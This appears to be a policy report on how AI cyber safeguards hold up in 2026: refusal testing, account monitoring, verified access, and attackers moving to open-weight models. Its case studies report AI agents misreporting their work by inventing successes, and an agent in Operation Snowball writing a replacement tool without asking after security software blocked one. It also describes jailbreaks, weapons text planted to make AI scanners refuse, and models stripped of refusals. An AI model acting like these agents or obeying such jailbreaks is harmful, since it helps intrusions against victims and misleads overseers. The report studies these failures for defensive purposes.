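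These percentages are best read as a measure of the models' trained refusals alone, not of how often attackers would succeed against a finished product. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system instructions and content filters that companies add, so the tests didn't include a classifier like the one on Fable 5. The prompts also covered much more than hacking, and the models did worst on single prompts about hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. No model resisted every attack, which is a good reason to have other layers of protection.

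The 15 models are also older than Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Cisco adds newer models to its public leaderboard, but a better score there would still come from testing a model without the rest of its safeguards.

### Looking across sessions and accounts

Account monitoring interrupts the second stage, after an attacker has gained at least some cooperation from an agent. It can also catch the first stage if the developer notices a user repeatedly failing to get past the guardrails. Repeated failures can reveal much that a classifier misses because it judges one exchange at a time.

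To continue the invented example, suppose an intrusion requires 20 successful requests and the classifier blocks 90% of the attacker's attempts. The attacker would need about 200 attempts on average, of which about 180 would be blocked. An honest user who sent 200 dual-use requests would have about ten blocked. The developer could learn very little about either person from one blocked request, but would see a large difference between their full records.

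Real attackers are harder to spot. They learn which wording works, and some spread their attempts over many accounts, as GTG-1002 did. The software recorded violations in under 1% of the sessions that security researchers at OALABS recovered. Legitimate testers are likely to trigger more blocks than other honest users because of their work. A high failure count is therefore a reason for a person to review an account, but not enough to ban it.

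A developer can only connect requests if it still has records of them. Anthropic requires requests to Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days so that it can detect misuse, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Thirty days would barely have covered the GTG-1002 campaign, from the first confirmed activity to the end of the investigation. If Anthropic deleted records after 30 days, an investigator who started at the end of a longer campaign, such as the Mexican breach, would have had no records of its first weeks.

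Retention can also force legitimate customers to use another model. A hospital or law firm, for example, may be unable to let an outside company store its requests, even for a month.

Monitoring also comes too late to prevent thefts like the six-hour one Google reported in September. It can end a longer campaign and supply examples for training the classifiers that act sooner. For attacks that take hours, the victim's own defences matter more, including limits on what an agent or a stolen key can access.

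### Finding out who is asking

Verified access, as in OpenAI's Trusted Access scheme, applies before the first stage. It lets a developer give security professionals a more permissive model while keeping strict safeguards for everyone else, but it doesn't detect attacks.

This makes a false claim of authorization much less useful. If permission to do such work depends on an identity check outside the conversation, the claim has no effect, and the attacker has to obtain a verified account instead, which is harder than making a false claim.

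Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their most capable cybersecurity models in 2026. Cisco received Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and changed its expectations of future attackers and its advice to customers based on what it learned from them. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos under Project Glasswing before Fable 5 came out.

A large security company can easily prove its identity, but a freelance tester, a student or a volunteer who maintains a small piece of open-source software may find this harder, and may need the help more. A developer may know little about its ordinary users. At the time of the June order, Anthropic had accounts for all its users but couldn't tell Americans from foreigners.

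Developers still need to monitor verified users, perhaps more closely than others, because an attacker who steals a verified account gets a model that refuses fewer requests.

For now, a tester outside Anthropic's programme who asks Fable 5 for high-risk work gets the same answer as an intruder.

### Refusals that help the attacker

Strict refusals can also protect malware. Many companies use language models to check software for malicious code, and those models are trained to avoid certain subjects. A criminal group that Google calls UNC6780 pasted schematics for biological and nuclear weapons into the comments in its malware's code so that AI scanners would refuse to inspect it, according to CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI's safety guardrails against it*. Comments are notes for human readers and don't affect how the program runs.

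The material was there only to set off the scanner. This resembles prompt injection, but the aim is to stop the model from working rather than give it a new task. According to SecurityBrief US, the goal is to make scanners fail or skip their analysis.

The trick works best against a badly designed scanner. In June, the security specialist Schneier (2026) described a similar case in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*. Some scanners give a language model the beginning of a file without clearly marking it as untrusted. The model may then refuse or become confused before it reaches the malicious part. Older methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching what the program does when it runs, still work because they don't need a model to process the file.

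A scanner that treats a refused file as safe lets the attacker's file through. It could instead treat the refusal as a warning and send the file to another tool or a person, because plans for a nuclear weapon seldom appear in ordinary software and their presence is suspicious.

Neither CTech nor SecurityBrief US reports how often the trick succeeded. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google Threat Intelligence Group included the trick in a report dated 8 September and expects other attackers to copy UNC6780, partly because its malware is now openly available. UNC6780 also steals credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

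This makes strict guardrails a bigger problem for defenders. Anthropic lists taking malware apart as a benign use that Fable 5 is meant to help with, but a file containing weapons text could set off safeguards meant for a different subject. Hugging Face's security team had a related problem when commercial models refused to help it reconstruct an attack. Verified access could help in both cases if it also changed how a model responds to the alarming material that defenders have to handle.

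### Why Anthropic found no cyber misuse of Fable or Mythos

In its September report, Anthropic attributes no malicious cyber activity to Fable or Mythos models. The models' safeguards may well be the reason, since Anthropic says they greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. No public account of the June bypass describes a confirmed attack, and all of them are based on testing or suspicion.

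But the absence of known cases is weak evidence, because the public could use Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of the period the report covers. The report describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Fable 5 was publicly available for three days in June and then from 1 July. Attackers need time to adopt a new model, and Anthropic then needs time to detect them. Mythos models had been available for longer, but only to organisations that Anthropic had selected.

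Fable 5 may also have had relatively few users. The commentator thezvi mentions its relatively low adoption rate in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Fewer users would mean fewer attackers, even if the safeguards made no difference. Attackers also had little need for Fable 5, since the older models had proved good enough to break into dozens of organisations.

Rerouting requests could also affect the figures. If an attacker selects Fable 5 and its classifiers pass the hacking requests to Opus 4.8, any harmful help comes from Opus. Anthropic doesn't explain how it would count such a case. It might reasonably record it as misuse of Opus. Fable 5's safeguards would have worked as designed, but the attacker could still have received help.

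Some misuse may have gone undetected. The Semafor article *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the government's decision was linked to concerns that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. According to Nolan, officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass that Amazon found. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations. Access alone would not prove that anyone had used the model for hacking.

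At least one malicious user did get answers from these models. Anthropic's report includes a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on the answers of a Fable or Mythos model to copy its abilities. Distillation can consist entirely of harmless-looking questions, which cyber classifiers would have little reason to block, so the case isn't evidence that those classifiers failed.

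Figures on attempted misuse of Fable 5 would make Anthropic's statement much more informative. Thousands of blocked attempts and no known successes would be strong evidence that the safeguards work, but the lack of misuse would be weak evidence if hardly anyone had tried.

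## Attackers move to models with weaker safeguards, July to November 2026

When a model refuses a request, the attacker can try another model, as one did in the logs described in Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*. If most attackers can do this, strict safeguards on the leading models do little to prevent misuse.

When a model refuses a request, the attacker has to switch to another, which takes effort and may mean using a less capable model. Open-weight models can make both the effort and the loss of capability small. Their developers can't withdraw them after release, and people who have the files can often remove the trained refusals easily, as the UK AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

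Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* makes this argument using the case of the low-skilled attacker whose logs OALABS recovered. The models that helped him were no longer the best available, so an open-weight model could probably have done the same. AISI's tests support this. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, gets as far in simulated network attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, the model he mostly used.

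GLM-5.2 also refuses very little. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5. The same run costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, but V4-Pro doesn't get as far.

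Three investigations from the second half of 2026 show how attackers fared with such models.

### An operator who settled on DeepSeek

In July 2026 Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai, in southern China, who had set up several coding agents but relied on one for autonomous attacks. That agent ran on a DeepSeek model inside an open-source harness with no safety layer of its own. The operator sent it tasks through Telegram.

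The operator had also installed Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and connected to both through an outside service that made the traffic harder to trace. The Claude Code history contains only ten entries, all connection tests and routine set-up, so it can't show how Claude would have responded to a request to help with an attack. Codex had access to the folders where the operator developed exploits, but no conversations with it survived.

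OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. It also confirmed that, before the researchers shared their findings, further attempts had led its systems to flag and disable an account it believes was part of the campaign.

Unit 42 infers that controls like these probably pushed the operator towards the most permissive model. That is plausible, but the operator may also have chosen DeepSeek partly out of habit, having already used it in a separate program that collected news about software flaws.

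The agent's autonomous attacks failed. In a session from 7 May, the researchers found no instructions after the first. The agent chose a recently published flaw in a tool for building AI applications and found 84 installations online, but it couldn't break into any because the attack depended on settings they didn't have. It then compared ten families of software and switched to a more widely used product. It found 25,209 installations in China and sampled about 100. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the agent couldn't get in without a login. It scanned more than 50 others and found nothing, and the session record ends there.

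The operator caused the confirmed damage manually, by taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The report's total of more than 460 targets combines the manual and autonomous attacks, so it is a poor measure of what the agent did.

Unit 42 considers the failure narrow because less carefully configured targets would have been open to attack. If that is right, a better model might have failed on these systems too. It might also have found another way in, but nobody has tested that.

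Another campaign the same month was much more successful. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, agents working almost autonomously mapped 21 connected Taiwanese government systems, compromised 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* calls the attack fully open source, which could refer to the harness as well as the model. The two reports differ on whether Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the breach or declined to comment.

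The Zhuhai operator's agent used DeepSeek's own online service, so the company could in principle have seen the requests and closed the account, as OpenAI did. Unit 42 doesn't mention any action by DeepSeek. The researchers learned of the campaign only because the agent, while carrying out a Telegram instruction, accidentally put the operator's whole home folder on the internet.

### Operation Snowball

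An exposed folder also revealed Operation Snowball, in which an agent running on DeepSeek Flash attacked a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations hosted on its systems for more than two weeks. The security company Malbear Labs published its findings on 8 November. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* that the folder held more than 70 session transcripts with no recorded refusals.

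The transcripts show that refusals didn't hinder the attacker. But the attacker used a very long jailbreak prompt, so we can't tell from the transcripts whether the model would have refused without it.

The operator did little after the start. Most of the operator's messages were short instructions to continue or stop, though the operator also chose which part of the network to attack and put three machines off limits. The agent got in through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in its software in August. When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement without asking.

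It is less clear how much the attacker stole. According to Malbear, the transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of login details, private keys and a healthcare organisation's directory of users and computers. The agent also reported reaching the provider's billing records and a database with what Malbear describes as millions of patient records. Its reports listed about 80 backups from a system that monitors the provider's business customers.

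Mascellino points out that Malbear doesn't say whether it checked any of these claims with a victim. It is also unclear how much of the data left the network and whether the attacker breached all 13 hosted organisations. The claim about patient records needs the most caution, because agents have invented successes before, as Claude did for GTG-1002, and this operator checked on the agent only occasionally.

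### BOSSAI

The records in *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, contain many refusals, unlike the Snowball transcripts. BOSSAI was a system of 12 AI agents, nine of them in use, that a man in Hualien, Taiwan, aimed at hundreds of organisations in at least 11 countries. Acronis examined more than 90,000 files on his server and watched the operation for 12 days.

"Hundreds" mostly describes what he hoped to do. *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agents collected data or got into systems at about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records* (Reyes, 2026) adds that they attacked about 15 more without a confirmed break-in. In at least eight countries, the agents had only scanned targets or queued them.

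Commercial models helped the operator build his infrastructure but resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness in a target. Several responded with requests for proof that the work was legal, then refused when he didn't provide it. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and their replies included lectures on cybercrime law. So open-weight models don't always comply, and the jailbreak prompt in Operation Snowball may have made a real difference.

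Acronis notes that nobody knows what the models would have done if he had forged a contract. Many attackers in the Cisco Talos and OALABS logs only had to claim they had permission. The refusals may therefore reflect both how he asked and how well the models recognised an attack.

He turned to "abliterated" models, which have been altered to remove their refusals, and ran them on his own equipment. These models were less effective, and he was short of computing power. Some of his agents counted failed attacks as successes or reported flaws that didn't exist, including a critical one at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre, according to Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026).

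The agents also had orders not to bother him. They skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope. They couldn't communicate with each other, so he copied results from one to the next by hand. The refusals had considerably slowed his work and lowered its quality.

He still did serious harm. The agents took emergency dispatch records for seven Taipei districts, including the time and street-level location of each incident. They used a default login to get into the database of a company that makes dispatch technology, and they collected data from three Thai universities. They also found a Taipei fire department system that publicly exposed patient data from 2018, including heart readings and ambulance video. The Hacker News notes that Acronis describes medical data as stolen in its summary, but describes the records only as exposed in its detailed account of this system.

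Taiwanese investigators said on 16 November that the attackers in their case had sold emergency data to funeral companies, which then contacted families soon after a death. Three people are under investigation and a court has ordered two of them detained, but nobody has been convicted. Acronis was highly confident that one person ran BOSSAI. The police haven't established what each of the three suspects did, and Radar Digital cautions that Acronis' findings don't link all of them to every attack.

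### What it costs to switch

At the start of the year, users of criminal forums described difficulties like the BOSSAI operator's. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found people of all skill levels trying to run their own models to avoid moderation and bans and keep their work private. Most were disappointed, and one seller of attack tools called the effort "more of a burden than something productive". Forum members put the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, with 3 to 12 months of training, and admitted that the models "hallucinate a lot" without heavy investment.

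The firm also cites test results from a legitimate security research tool, which rated locally run models as "often broken" at writing exploits, while the leading commercial models wrote code that at least compiled. The firm concludes that commercial models remained the productive choice even for openly malicious users.

The most impressive malware in the same report is VoidLink, a framework of more than 88,000 lines. A single developer wrote it in less than a week using a commercial coding agent from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Check Point Research estimates that the work would normally take three teams 30 weeks.

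These findings are now dated, since some of the models that forum members were installing were from 2023, and GLM-5.2 came out months after the report. Forums also reveal little about the best attackers, who, as the firm acknowledges, leave few traces there.

Switching has since become easier. In September 2026 a startup began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, with weakened refusals. The startup runs the model on its own servers, according to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), so customers don't need expensive hardware. But they have to send their requests to a company that could monitor them and close their accounts.

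Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it less capable. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* that an intruder secretly replaced a hosted DeepSeek model with an altered copy for 53 hours in November. The copy refused almost nothing but scored the same as the original on two capability tests. The BOSSAI operator's poor results may therefore have been due more to the size of model he could run than to the missing refusals.

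Staying with a closed model also has drawbacks for attackers. Forum members who asked for Claude jailbreaks were told that the easy public ones no longer worked, and that new ones were expensive to develop because the provider eventually closes the accounts. The ability to monitor and close accounts is the main advantage a closed model's developer has, because it can end a campaign even when the model fails to refuse.

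Many attackers kept using models with stronger safeguards, either alone or alongside weaker ones. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) is the security company Hunt.io's second report on a campaign that combined the two. Its first, in July, described an operator who used Claude Code and DeepSeek in intrusions across four countries. The second campaign had different infrastructure and targets, including the archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party, but commercial models again carried out parts of the attack. The Russian spy and the extortionists in Anthropic's September report also used Claude.

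Their choice suggests that a closed model offered them something DeepSeek didn't, which is evidence that models aren't all interchangeable. It also suggests that the guardrails didn't block most of their requests, because the attackers probably wouldn't have kept using models that did.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Attackers would lose a lot by switching to open-weight models if those models were years behind closed ones. Several groups have measured the gap by matching each open-weight model with a closed model that performs about as well, then comparing release dates or the dates when each level of ability first appeared. The UK's AISI used short hacking tasks and long simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 estimate based on a combined score for cyber ability. Lyptus Research used 291 offensive tasks in a study described in The Decoder's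 *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Open-weight models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models in general on offensive tasks | 5.7 months |
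| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a combined cyber score | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates are close, given how different the tests are. The US government's CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. Open-weight models may be further behind in hacking than in general, since Epoch AI estimated in May that the overall gap was four months.

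Lyptus measured models' ability by how long a task would take a human expert, and found that the length of task the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. An attacker using an open model 5.7 months behind would therefore be limited to tasks about half as long, or about an hour and a half of expert work when the best models could handle roughly three hours. The attacker can make up some of the difference by letting the model work for longer. One closed model went from handling 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when the researchers gave it five times as much text to work with.

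The average also hides sudden jumps. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest improvements since it began testing, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models, though GLM-5.2 was only four months behind Opus 4.6. Attackers who need the capabilities of those closed models currently have much worse alternatives than the figures in months suggest.

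The open models also struggle more with long attacks than with short tasks. One of AISI's simulations is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them and the simulated networks have no defenders.

### How much ability an attack needs

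Much of the harm in these cases took little ability. In the BOSSAI case, the successful attacks exploited default logins, publicly accessible systems and a well-known type of database flaw. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving AI mundane tasks and using it to develop advanced malware. That increase may have other causes, but an attacker loses very little by using a six-month-old model for mundane work.

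The substitution argument is largely right for such attacks. A refusal from Claude or GPT may delay an inexperienced attacker, and monitoring may catch one who persists, but other models can do the same work.

The argument is weaker for attacks that need the newest abilities, such as finding flaws that nobody else knows about or getting through a well-defended network without help. Attackers can't yet download a model that is equally good at these tasks, so the safeguards on models such as Fable 5 do restrict what attackers can do, but only for a limited time. An attacker no longer needs a closed model to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users receive the updates. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

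AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models without the safeguards. Current estimates put the gap at about half a year. How much this time helps depends on whether organisations install the fixes. Besides the flaw that Cisco had fixed in August, the agent in Operation Snowball broke into machines through two others, whose entries in the public catalogue of software flaws date from 2020 and 2013.
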